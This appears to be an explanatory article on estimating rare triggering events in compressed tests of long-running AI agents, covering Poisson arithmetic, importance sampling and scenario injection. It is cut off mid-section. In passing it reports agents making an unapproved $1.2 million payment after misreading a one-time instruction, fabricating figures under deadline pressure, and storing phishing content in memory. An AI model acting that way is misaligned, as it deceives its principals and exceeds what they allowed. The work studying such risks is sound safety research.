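# Rare triggering events in compressed tests of long-running AI agents, and oversampling to restore them

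## Why short runs miss rare events

A long-running AI agent is an AI system that works over weeks or months and carries something forward from one task to the next. Most combine a large language model with software that lets the model read files, send messages and run programs. According to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), such agents came into mainstream use in early 2026 with the release of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants that people reach through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

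Unlike a chatbot without memory, a long-running agent can act differently in June because of something that happened in March. Before release, developers would like to know what six months of use will do to an agent, especially whether it will cause a lasting value change, meaning a shift in what the agent favours or permits that persists into later, unrelated tasks. (Experimenters infer this shift from behaviour, so "value" doesn't imply an inner life.) An interaction that starts such a change is a triggering event. Most laboratories can't spend six months on each test, so they run shorter versions, which will probably miss any event that happens only a few times in six months.

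### What an agent carries forward

Agent state is whatever passes from one task to the next. The simplest form is written notes. OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two layers of them: daily logs of observations and events, and a curated file of long-term facts, preferences and decisions. In private sessions, the software puts the curated file into the model's context, the text the model works from when it replies. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the logs for today and yesterday are read at the start of a session, and a search tool covers everything older. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) points out that the agent edits these files itself as it works. The edited files are then used in the next session.

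State can also take the form of stored transcripts. The system saves past exchanges word for word and later supplies either all of them or the ones that resemble the current task. Transcripts preserve the circumstances of a request, which notes may omit, and this difference matters a good deal for rare events. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example in which acting without checking is right in one context and harmful in every other. If a note records the action but not its context, it covers every context instead of only the one where the action is right. A note written in unusual circumstances can therefore remain after every trace of those circumstances is gone.

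Further training on an agent's own experience also directly changes the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. This is slower than writing a note because the new memories become usable only after a new training run, and such runs have sometimes damaged what the model could already do (Herd, 2025, *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*). *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, also counts an agent's tools, skill library and workflow rules as state.

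The weights can stay frozen throughout and the agent will still change. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, write the process as a recursion:

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; \theta)$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory at session $t$, $H_t$ is the dialogue of that session, $U$ is the procedure that writes to memory, and $\theta$ denotes its settings, including which model does the writing. Each memory depends on the one before it, so an event in session 40 can affect session 4,000 even if nobody mentions it again, as long as some trace survives the rewrites in between. The order of events also matters, because a second event acts on the memory the first one left.

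### Why laboratories compress

A hypothetical office agent handles about 1,000 interactions a day, or 180,000 in six months. If each interaction takes thirty seconds of computing, a single full-length test lasts about two months. Extra computers can run more agents in parallel, but they can't shorten the test, because each interaction needs the state that the previous one left. A developer who wants to compare four models with three memory designs, and to repeat each combination a few times, will not run these tests at full length. A run of 3,000 interactions takes about a day.

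A compressed run is a laboratory run with far fewer ordinary interactions than the deployment it stands for. Most published tests are compressed runs. Zhu and colleagues simulate long deployments with 50 to 200 generated sessions. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a run of more than 800 steps, all on benign web tasks. Live trials with people are short as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Shapira and colleagues, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had persistent memories, email and file system access. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) recommends long-horizon simulation before deployment because models that do very well on single-turn tests can still drift over long contexts. The recommendation is sensible, but it does not specify what the simulated months should contain.

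### Rare inputs and rare outputs

"Rare" can describe two different things. One is a rare output from an unchanged system. Language models are probabilistic, so the same prompt can yield many different replies, a few of them very unlikely. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, at the current scale of use, replies too improbable to appear in testing will appear with some regularity after release. If a model answers a routine question with abuse once in ten million times, that is bad for the user who receives the answer, but the next user gets the same model. Testers can also study this problem conveniently by drawing many replies to the same prompt in parallel.

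A rare input that changes the agent is harder to study because the immediate reply may look ordinary, and any damage would appear over the thousands of interactions that follow. To find it, a tester has to supply the input, let the agent store something, and then keep running the agent on unrelated work.

An unusual demand is the mildest example. Liang and colleagues describe a user who says "go ahead, no need to check with me" during a routine clean-up of files. The agent notes this one-time request as a standing rule for future sessions, and later sends a simulated payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account. Nobody intends any harm. How rare such a demand is depends on the user, since some people say such things daily.

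*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes two crises that suit an office setting. In one, all of the primary research data disappears when an agent advising a start-up is halfway through its analysis. In the other, investors threaten to withdraw $500,000 of bridge funding unless a validation report arrives within two weeks. If the agent gets through by inventing figures, and stores what it did as a method that worked, it can reuse that method at the next deadline.

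A hostile encounter might be a phishing email telling the agent that a regular supplier has changed its bank account. Refusing to pay that day doesn't remove the risk if the agent also saves the false account number in its notes. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that misleading content in memory can resurface long after the original exchange is out of view and be treated as established knowledge.

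The two meanings overlap somewhat when an agent has memory. If the agent saves one of its own very improbable replies to a file, that reply becomes an input to every session that loads the file. A rare output can therefore be a triggering event itself, and a test that draws single replies and discards them will miss what happens next.

### The arithmetic of a clean run

If one type of triggering event has a probability of 1 in 60,000 at each of the office agent's 180,000 interactions, the expected number of these events in six months is 180,000 / 60,000 = 3.

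Three is only an average. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently and at a steady average rate. If the expected number is $\lambda$, the probability of exactly $k$ events is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

and the probability of no events at all is simply $e^{-\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 3$, exactly three events occur in about 22% of deployments, none in 5%, and six or more in 8%. So an event that is extremely rare per interaction is close to certain per agent: 95% of agents deployed this way will go through at least one.

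If triggering events occur on average once per 60,000 interactions, a compressed run of 3,000 interactions has an expected count of 3,000 / 60,000 = 0.05. The probability that it contains at least one event is $1 - e^{-0.05}$, or 4.9%. Even if a laboratory does one run a day for twenty days, for a total of 60,000 interactions and an expected count of one, the probability that it sees no triggering event is $e^{-1}$, or 37%.

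After twenty clean runs, the laboratory can bound the event rate with the standard rule of three. If $n$ interactions pass without an event, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the event probability $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely, so $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$ the left side is close to $e^{-np}$, and $e^{-3}$ is almost exactly 0.05, so $p \approx 3/n$. The twenty runs contain 60,000 interactions, which gives a limit of 1 in 20,000. At that rate the six-month deployment would contain nine events. A single clean run of 3,000 interactions gives a limit of 1 in 1,000, or 180 events in the deployment. To lower the limit to one event per deployment, the laboratory would need 540,000 clean interactions, three times as many as in the deployment itself.

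These figures overstate how well a short run captures rare events, for two reasons. First, they are right only if the laboratory draws its interactions from the same mix as real use, and a generator that wasn't written to produce phishing emails will produce none, however many sessions it runs. Second, they are right only if events are independent, and real events often cluster. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, studied 479 occasions between late 2017 and late 2019 when self-driving cars under test in California dropped out of autonomous mode. They fitted a Poisson model for each of four manufacturers, with miles driven as the exposure, and compared the scatter of the monthly counts with the scatter the model predicts. A ratio near 1 means that the model fits. The ratio was about 1.1 for Cruise and Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI.

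Clustering makes runs without events more common and less informative. Suppose the office agent's events come in close pairs (an angry client writes twice), with one pair per 120,000 interactions. The average is still three events per deployment, but twenty short runs now have a 61% chance of containing no events. And 60,000 interactions without an event are consistent with as many as eighteen events per deployment, instead of nine.

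### Event count and event density

The obvious remedy is to put the missing events back by hand. This runs into a problem that no amount of care removes. Call the number of triggering events in a run the event count, and the number of triggering events per ordinary interaction the event density. Then

$$\text{event count} = \text{event density} \times \text{ordinary interactions}$$

A compressed run can't match the deployment in both the number of rare events and their density, because it would then need just as many interactions. Cutting 180,000 interactions to 3,000 is a 60-fold reduction, so if the density stays the same, the number of rare events falls by a factor of 60, and if the number stays the same, the density rises by a factor of 60.

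| Run | Ordinary interactions | Triggering events | Event density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 180,000 | 3 expected | 1 in 60,000 |
| Compressed, density kept | 3,000 | 0.05 expected | 1 in 60,000 |
| Compressed, one event placed | 3,000 | 1 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Compressed, count kept | 3,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |

The problem arises when a laboratory drops ordinary interactions to save computing, not when it runs the test faster. Pan and colleagues, following earlier work by Hong and others, list several ways to accelerate a test. One of them, use-rate acceleration, puts the system through more task cycles in a given time. If a laboratory could run all 180,000 interactions in a week this way, it would preserve both the count and the density of rare events.

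There is reason to think that the density of events matters even if the events themselves are realistic. *OEP* (2026) reports that misleading cases had little effect when they made up a small share of the experience an agent was condensing into lessons, because ordinary cases diluted them, but could dominate the lessons when their share was high. Density also affects whether the agent still has one event in view when the next arrives. With three events in 180,000 interactions, the office agent has on average sixty days of routine work between events, and by then it has long stopped automatically reading the daily log that recorded the earlier one. With three events in 3,000 interactions, at the same 1,000 a day, an event arrives daily, and the agent still reads yesterday's log when today's event comes in. If the laboratory instead spreads the 3,000 interactions over six months of simulated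 dates, each day's log holds about seventeen interactions rather than a thousand, and an event takes up sixty times its normal share of the log.

A short run also leaves less time after an event. Suppose an event changes the agent's behavior, and the change wears off after 10,000 ordinary interactions as newer notes displace the one about the event. A run of 3,000 interactions ends before that happens, so the tester records the change as permanent, although it would be temporary in the deployment.

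Keeping the natural density avoids these problems but leaves almost nothing to observe. It also makes it hard to study how events affect each other. At natural rates, only about one in 50,000 runs of 3,000 interactions contains three or more events, so it is impractical to test how a third crisis affects an agent that two earlier ones have already altered. Placing a single event in each run is a compromise that raises density 20-fold instead of 60-fold, but it also can't show these combined effects.

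No published study appears to have oversampled triggering events in a compressed run, making them more frequent than in deployment, and then tested for lasting value change. Xu and colleagues come closest. Their agent works through fourteen linked consulting tasks, and a pressure event precedes each task with probability 0.5, which makes about seven events per project. They chose their settings to keep the simulation neither too easy nor impossibly hard, rather than to match how often real consultants face such events, and they measured deception during the project rather than conduct in unrelated work afterwards. Zhu and colleagues inject a single event, replacing the model that maintains the memory, and compare the result with a matched run without that event. They score whether the agent still has its facts right.

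Lasting changes of disposition appear in simpler simulations. In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), a "life event" reverses the payoff of each simulated agent's dominant disposition after 300 steps, and all 150 agents with the proposed design abandon that disposition, in a median of 152 steps. In *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026), experiences of betrayal and accountability lead agents to enforce rules more strictly and set more self-protective boundaries, and the shift persists. Both simulations have built-in numerical dispositions or traits and rules for updating them. They show that such a design can produce lasting change, but provide little evidence about whether a language model with a folder of notes would change in the same way.

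Researchers can respond to this dilemma in three ways. With oversampling, they make rare events common in the test, then weight each result by how probable it would have been in deployment. With scenario injection, they place a chosen event at a chosen moment to see how the agent responds, without trying to match how often the event occurs in deployment. With replay and branching, they keep natural rates, either by rerunning a model on recorded interactions from real use or by copying an agent's saved state and continuing the copies separately.

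## Oversampling rare events and reweighting the results

The simplest way to see how a rare event affects an agent is to make the event common in the test. The raw results are then misleading, because the agent encounters the event more often than it would in real use. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each result by the probability of that run in real use divided by its probability in the test.

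Suppose 5% of runs would contain a crisis at natural rates, and the laboratory raises this to 50%. It does 100 runs and finds a lasting value change in 20 of the 50 runs with a crisis and in none of the others. Each crisis run gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each quiet run gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The weighted estimate is 20 × 0.1 / 100 = 2%. Multiplying the rates gives the same result, since 5% of natural runs have a crisis and 40% of crises cause a change. At natural rates, the laboratory would have needed about 1,000 runs to see 20 changes.

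### The estimator and its condition

Let $x$ be the complete record of one run. Call its probability at natural rates $p(x)$ and its probability in the test $q(x)$. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the run ends in a lasting value change and 0 if it doesn't. The laboratory wants the natural rate of change, $\mu = \sum_x f(x)\,p(x)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves this sum unchanged:

$$\mu = \sum_x f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[f(x)\,w(x)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

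The right-hand side is an average over runs from the test, so the laboratory can estimate it by doing $N$ test runs and averaging the weighted results:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)\,w(x_i)$$

Over many repetitions this estimate averages out to exactly $\mu$, however heavily the laboratory oversamples. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased.

Reweighting requires $q(x)$ to be above zero wherever $f(x)p(x)$ is not zero (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*), so the test must be able to produce every kind of run that contributes to the result. If some kind of run causes lasting change in real use but can't occur in the test, the estimate omits its contribution and is too low by exactly that amount. Further test runs will never reveal the gap.

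A test can easily break this condition by accident. Suppose the laboratory places exactly one triggering event in every compressed run of the hypothetical office agent, which would naturally average 0.05 events per run of 3,000 interactions. At natural rates, about 0.12% of these runs would contain two or more events, but the test can't produce any such runs. If each event independently has a 20% chance of causing lasting change, the estimate is only 4% too low. But if the damage came only from a second event soon after the first, the estimate would be zero. An agent may also drift through slow accumulation without any triggering event, and a test with an event in every run would miss that.

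An unbiased estimate can still be a bad one, because it may be right on average while being wildly wrong almost every time. The variance of one weighted result is

$$\sigma_q^2 = \sum_x \frac{\big(f(x)\,p(x)\big)^2}{q(x)} - \mu^2$$

This becomes very large if the test seldom produces a run that matters a lot in real use, because $q(x)$ is in the denominator. The ideal test would produce only runs with $f(x) = 1$, in their natural proportions. Every weighted result would then equal $\mu$, and a single run would be enough. We can't build that test without already knowing $\mu$, but a good test approximates it by making the outcome frequent without changing the relative frequency of the different ways it comes about.

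Laboratories usually monitor the weights through the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative as the weighted ones:

$$N_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 100 runs have equal weights, $N_e$ is 100, but if one run has nearly all the weight, $N_e$ is close to 1. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that for large samples $N_e$ is about $N/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that in a fairly general setting the number of runs needed is roughly $\exp(D)$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Heavy oversampling is dangerous because the number of runs needed grows exponentially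 with this divergence.

In an example from Owen, a software project consists of ten tasks of random length and takes about 18 days on average, and the problem is to estimate the chance that it takes more than 70. Making every task four times as long on average produces plenty of late projects, but 10,000 simulated projects then have an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them carries 43% of the weight. Owen next lengthens only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 simulated projects, the effective sample size is 7,470 and the variance is about 1,200 times lower than with plain sampling. Oversampling works better when it distorts only what drives the outcome, which for a long-running agent means oversampling the triggering events and leaving the ordinary work unchanged.

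### The record on systems that stay fixed

Importance sampling has worked well where the system under test doesn't learn. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) simulated short drives on a two-lane highway. The surrounding cars behaved like the drivers in a large body of recorded traffic, except that selected cars made a hostile manoeuvre at selected moments, with a probability that a neural network had learned. The raw crash rate was 3.21 × 10⁻³ per drive, about 20,000 times the natural rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷. After weighting, the crash rate matched the natural rate to within the precision of the test. For the same precision, the method needed 91,000 drives on average instead of 190 million.

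Feng and colleagues also tried a variant that trained the surrounding cars on data from their own current behaviour. This raised the crash rate during training, but the resulting test was less accurate and underestimated the natural crash rate.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied the method to very small language models with one, two or four layers. They used deterministic models and estimated how often a random input would make the model choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word). They measured the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running the models on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. Each estimation method was limited to 2¹⁶ model calls, about 65,000, so plain sampling would usually not produce the token even once. Two versions of importance sampling did better than plain sampling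 and better than two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations.

This work is closer to the problem of triggering events than most later work, because it oversamples inputs. But importance sampling must find some inputs that produce the behaviour, or the estimate is zero, and this weakness carries over to triggering events. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that this happens often for the rarest tokens. They search the space of internal activations instead, which produces fewer zeros but requires a fitted approximation of how activations are distributed.

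*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models of a more useful size. It fixes the user's question and oversamples harmful answers, using 313 harmful questions and five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B responds harmfully to 1.6% of the questions when sampled once per question, but gives at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when 10,000 random answers are drawn for each. For many questions, harmful answers are therefore too rare to show up in a normal test.

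To make harmful answers common, Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of each model by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. The unsafe version generates the answers, an automated judge marks the harmful ones, and each answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, the procedure can blend some of the original model into the unsafe version at every token, which also guarantees that the unsafe version can produce anything the original can, or it can use the unsafe version only for the opening and the original for the rest. The procedure searches on a subset of the questions for the combination of steering strength, blending and switching point that gives the most stable estimates. The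 results match brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. The rewording sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for Phi-4 went from about one in a million to 19%. An agent test that includes "a crisis" therefore has to be able to produce many versions of the message that presents it, rather than rely on one carefully written email.

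*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities of much rarer events. They train a copy of the model to produce the rare output, with a penalty for departing too far from the original, and adjust the penalty during training according to the effective sample size. Their 319 events are mostly appearances of a particular token somewhere in the text, which are of little interest in themselves but allow accurate reference probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, the method is more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training the copy is counted. With only 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for the rarest events on that model fall within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability, on average across events, and most are closer.

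The computing needed for training matters when events are only moderately rare. For an event with a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻³ (three common words in a set order), the full procedure takes about sixty times as much computing as plain sampling. For a sequence with a probability of about one in a million, it takes about one thirty-fifth as much. Plain sampling is therefore a better choice than training a special model for an event that occurs in 1% of a laboratory's runs.

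Yang and colleagues have a name for the failure that matters most here. Under-coverage occurs when the test gives too little probability to some way in which the event naturally comes about. Suppose that a model can be abusive in two ways, and that the modified copy produces one of them constantly and the other almost never. The abuse rate in the test is high, the weights in the sample look tidy, and the estimate leaves out half the problem. On the rare occasions when the neglected kind does turn up, it has an enormous weight. Yang and colleagues split the relative variance of the estimate into two parts:

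$$\frac{N\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2} = \frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}$$

Here $r$ is the share of test samples that show the event, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the test distorts the natural mix of ways the event happens. Oversampling shrinks the left-hand term but tends to increase the right-hand one. The effective sample size can't rule out under-coverage, because it uses only the weights of samples the laboratory has seen, and under-coverage concerns samples it hasn't seen.

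Other methods reach the tail in different ways. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes combining samples from several distributions, each biased to a different degree, and applies this to whole completions by a small story-writing model. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, they got no hits below a probability of about 10⁻⁵. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unmodified and shift computing effort towards half-finished answers that look likely to reach the event.

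None of these systems learns during the test. The car drives the same way on every trip, and each language model starts every answer with the same weights and no memory of previous answers. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations of several turns, but they tested only single questions on models that don't reason before answering. These results therefore show that importance sampling can efficiently measure how often a fixed system fails. They don't show whether it can measure how often events change a system, which depends on what is reweighted.

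### Weighting whole runs

When an agent learns, the weight has to apply to the run as a whole, because it has to reflect everything that happened to the agent. Suppose an agent has been through ten crises in three days when, at interaction 2,900, it gets a routine request to book travel. Routine requests are about as common in the test as in real use, so a weight for that interaction alone would be close to 1, even though almost no deployed agent has a similar history.

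This sounds hopeless, because nobody can write down the probability that a language model with a folder of notes will store one thing and not another. Fortunately nobody has to. Let $e_t$ be what the agent meets at interaction $t$, either ordinary work or a triggering event, and let $s_t$ be the agent state at that point. Let $A(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, e_t)$ be the probability that the agent moves from one state to the next. If the laboratory changes only the frequency of events, the weight of a run is

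$$w(x) = \prod_{t} \frac{p(e_t)\,A(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, e_t)}{q(e_t)\,A(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, e_t)} = \prod_t \frac{p(e_t)}{q(e_t)}$$

The probability of the agent's own behaviour, including everything it learns, appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight, so it cancels. This holds however complicated the agent is, as long as the same agent runs in both settings and gets the same kind of ordinary work. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) uses the same cancellation for sequential systems whose transition probabilities are unknown.

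This is the best argument for importance sampling in tests of long-running agents. A common worry is that an agent with too many crises in its memory is no longer the agent the developer will release. That is true of the individual run, and the weight takes it into account: a run with far more events than deployment would supply counts for next to nothing. (*FIRE*, a 2022 framework for computer networks, instead puts weights inside the learner's own updates, which changes what the learner becomes.)

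If events are independent and occur at a steady rate, only their number matters. Let the natural mean be $m$ events per run and the test mean $v$. Dividing one Poisson probability by the other gives the weight of a run with $n$ events:

$$w(n) = \frac{e^{-m}m^n/n!}{e^{-v}v^n/n!} = e^{\,v-m}\left(\frac{m}{v}\right)^{n}$$

For the office agent, $m = 0.05$. If the test averages one event per run, a run with no events has a weight of 2.6, a run with one event has a weight of 0.13, and a run with two events has a weight of 0.0065.

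Here the number of runs needed does not depend on the length of each run, which is a considerable advantage over steering the model itself. The multi-turn formula of Angell and colleagues multiplies together one ratio per reply. Suppose steering shifts the distribution of each reply by a divergence of only 0.01. Over 3,000 replies the divergences add up to 30, and by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule the laboratory would need something like $e^{30}$, or ten trillion, runs.

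The effective sample size also has a simple form. The average squared weight in the test is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2] = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} e^{\,v-2m}\,\frac{(m^2/v)^n}{n!} = e^{\,v-2m+m^2/v} = e^{(v-m)^2/v}$$

Since the average weight is 1, the effective share of runs is the inverse of the average squared weight, $e^{-(v-m)^2/v}$. For the office agent, this share is about 41% when the test mean $v$ is one event per run, 5.5% when it is three, and 0.005% when it is ten. In the last case, 20,000 runs give an effective sample size of about one.

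### A worked example

Suppose that each event has a 20% chance of causing a lasting value change in the office agent, independently of the others, and that nothing else does. At natural rates, the share of short runs that end in lasting change is $1 - e^{-0.2 \times 0.05}$, or 1.0%. Call this the true rate. The variance of the weighted result is

$$\sigma_q^2 = e^{\,v-2m}\left(e^{m^2/v} - e^{0.8\,m^2/v}\right) - \mu^2$$

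because a run with $n$ events escapes change with probability $0.8^n$. Plain sampling has a variance of $\mu(1-\mu)$. The last column of the table gives the number of runs that brings the standard error down to a tenth of the true rate.

| Mean events per run | Runs that end in lasting change | Effective share of runs | Variance against plain sampling | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (plain sampling) | 1% | 100% | same | 9,950 |
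| 1 | 18% | 41% | 8.7 times lower | 1,145 |
| 3 | 45% | 5.5% | 3.4 times lower | 2,960 |
| 10 | 86% | 0.005% | about 100 times higher | 1,010,000 |

A short run takes about a day of computing. With a hundred machines, the laboratory could finish in less than two weeks by oversampling to one event per run, whereas plain sampling would take more than three months.

Oversampling greatly improves the estimated rate of lasting change, even though it cuts the effective sample size by 59%, because lasting change happens only in runs with events, and those runs have small, fairly similar weights. The effective sample size describes how well the weighted runs would measure something unrelated to the events, such as the agent's average score on routine work, and oversampling only makes that measurement worse. Owen notes this weakness in the formula for effective sample size, which treats the weights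 as unrelated to the results.

The best test mean $v$ is close to one event per run, almost regardless of the other numbers. When the real-use mean $m$ is small, the variance is roughly proportional to $e^v/v$, which is lowest at $v = 1$. In real use, nearly every run with an event has exactly one, and the test produces fewer such runs when $v$ is below 1, because more runs have no event, or above 1, because more have several.

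With ten events per run, the test appears to work well because 86% of runs end in lasting change. But the estimate depends mainly on runs with exactly one event, and only about one test run in 2,200 is of that kind. If the laboratory does 100 runs, there is a 76% chance that every one of them contains at least three events. The estimate then averages about 0.001%, a thousandth of the true rate, and a developer would conclude that lasting change is extremely rare even though it occurred in most of the test runs. In rare cases, a run with a single event ends in lasting change. Its weight of 105 then raises the estimate to at least 105%, which is impossible.

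The standard protection is what Owen calls a defensive mixture, in which the laboratory does a fixed share of its runs at natural rates and computes every weight against the combined test, with natural and oversampled runs taken together. If a tenth of the runs are natural, no weight can exceed 10. In the example with ten events per run, this reduces the variance from 100 times that of plain sampling to about 9 times. The mixture therefore limits the damage from a bad choice of oversampling rates, but plain sampling would still have been more precise in this example.

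Mixtures are more useful when there are several kinds of event. Suppose the office agent can meet an odd demand, a crisis or a hostile encounter, each with a natural mean of 0.05 per run. If the laboratory raises all three means to one in every run, the effective share is 41% cubed, or about 7%. If it instead raises only one kind in each run, chosen at random, and weights every run against the whole mixture, the effective share is about 44%. The drawback is that few runs combine two kinds of event. Owen mentions an application to electricity grids with around 5,000 ways to fail, so the method scales well, but it covers only the failures that somebody has thought of.

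Under-coverage can occur here too. For example, half of the office agent's events might be fake supplier emails and half odd demands from managers. The laboratory raises the emails to one per run, but its generator writes the odd demands at only a tenth of their natural rate. With 100 runs, there is a 95% chance that no odd demand causes a lasting change. The estimate is then typically about 0.5%, half the true rate, and the error cannot be detected from the observed weights. If an odd demand does cause a lasting change in a run without emails, that run has a weight of 26 and adds 26 percentage points to the estimate.

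The formula also requires the right distribution of event counts. If events come in pairs, as with the angry client who writes twice, a short run with two events is about twenty times as common as the Poisson distribution implies, and Poisson weights will undercount those runs by the same factor. A laboratory that knows the true distribution can correct this by weighting each run by the natural probability of its count divided by the test probability. The laboratory also has to estimate the natural rate, and an error of a factor of three in $m$ produces an error of about a factor of three in the answer.

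However, the laboratory can change $m$ afterwards without new runs. Owen describes reusing one set of simulations to answer "what if" questions about other distributions, and this suits agents well. If one customer's staff send odd demands four times as often as another's, the laboratory can set $m$ to 0.2, recompute the weights, and estimate that customer's rate from the same runs.

### From the short run to the deployment

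The weighted estimate of 1% applies to a run of 3,000 interactions at natural rates, or about three days of office work, but the developer asked about six months. Over the 180,000 interactions in six months, the agent meets three events on average. If each has the same 20% chance of causing lasting change, the probability that at least one does is $1 - e^{-0.2 \times 3}$, or 45%.

The arithmetic is easy because it treats the deployment as sixty short runs laid end to end. This requires two strong assumptions, that an event has the same effect whether the previous one happened an hour ago, two months ago or never, and that any change lasts to the end. Importance sampling doesn't test either assumption.

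Small changes to the example can greatly alter the six-month figure while leaving the rate for short runs at about 1%. Suppose the first event leaves a trace in the agent's notes, so that every later event has a 50% chance of causing lasting change instead of 20%. The rate for short runs rises only from 1.00% to 1.02%, because so few of them contain two events, but the six-month figure rises from 45% to 67%. Or suppose every event keeps its 20% chance, but the change wears off after 10,000 interactions. Short runs still give 1%, but the chance that the agent is in a changed state at the end of six months falls to about 3%.

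The test runs contain some evidence about repeated events. At a mean of three events per run, most runs have two or more, so a laboratory can compare how often lasting change follows one, two or three events. It should report those rates before weighting, because the weights for natural short runs make runs with repeated events count for almost nothing. A run with three events has a weight of less than 0.0001. The laboratory could also set the target mean to three, the event count of the full deployment. All the weights then equal 1, and the estimate is the raw figure of 45%. But the three events still happen within 3,000 interactions, at sixty times the natural density.

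No choice of weights removes this problem, because the estimator requires the test to give a nonzero probability to every history that could occur in deployment. A six-month history has 180,000 interactions, usually with tens of thousands between one event and the next. A run of 3,000 interactions can't reproduce such a history, so the test gives every six-month history a probability of zero. Reweighting can correct for how often events occur in the test runs, but it can't add the long gaps between events.

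A laboratory can at least check whether the gap between events matters over the range it can test. It might place two events 500, 3,000 and 12,000 interactions apart, continue each run for the same time after the second event, and compare the rates of lasting change. If the rate hardly varies with the gap, the step from 1% to 45% becomes more believable, although it still extends a pattern seen over days to a gap of two months. If the rate falls or rises steadily as the gap widens, the simple calculation is wrong, and the trend shows whether its estimate is too high or too low.

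## Injecting scenarios and stress testing

Importance sampling needs a natural rate for every event it reweights, but scenario injection, which simply places a chosen event in a run, does not. The result is a conditional claim, "if this happens, the agent does that", which applies equally to a customer who meets the event every week and to one who meets it once in ten years. For an event $E$,

$$P(E \text{ occurs and changes the agent}) = P(E) \times P(\text{change} \mid E)$$

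and injection measures only the second factor. If the hypothetical office agent has a 20% chance of lasting change after an event, 400 runs with an injected event bring the standard error down to a tenth of that figure, however rare the event is. Oversampling needed 1,145 runs to estimate the overall rate of change with the same relative precision.

A developer can often act on the second factor alone. Suppose a forged email leads the agent to send $1.2 million to a fraudster in 20% of injected runs, and a rule requiring human approval would cost $10,000 per deployment. The expected loss per email is $240,000, so the rule pays for itself if the email reaches more than one deployment in 24. The developer doesn't need to know whether the true rate is 1 in 3 or 1 in 10, because the rule is worth adopting at either rate. Frequency matters only if the plausible rates fall on both sides of 1 in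 24, and this seldom happens with very severe events because their break-even rates are so low.

Engineers have long tested computer systems by injecting faults. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between AI agents, gives the usual reasons: many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in live use. The practice began with emulated hardware faults and now includes chaos engineering, in which engineers cause controlled failures in production systems. A test that injects deliberately severe conditions is a stress test, which shows how a system responds to those conditions but not how often they arise.

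### Designing an injection for a long run

An event can change an agent permanently only if some trace of it enters the agent state. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) periodically added unrelated passages to the prompts of agents that interacted for 200 rounds. The passages shifted the agents' output, but it soon returned to its usual narrow range. The experiment didn't write the passages into persistent memory, so it couldn't show what effect storing them would have.

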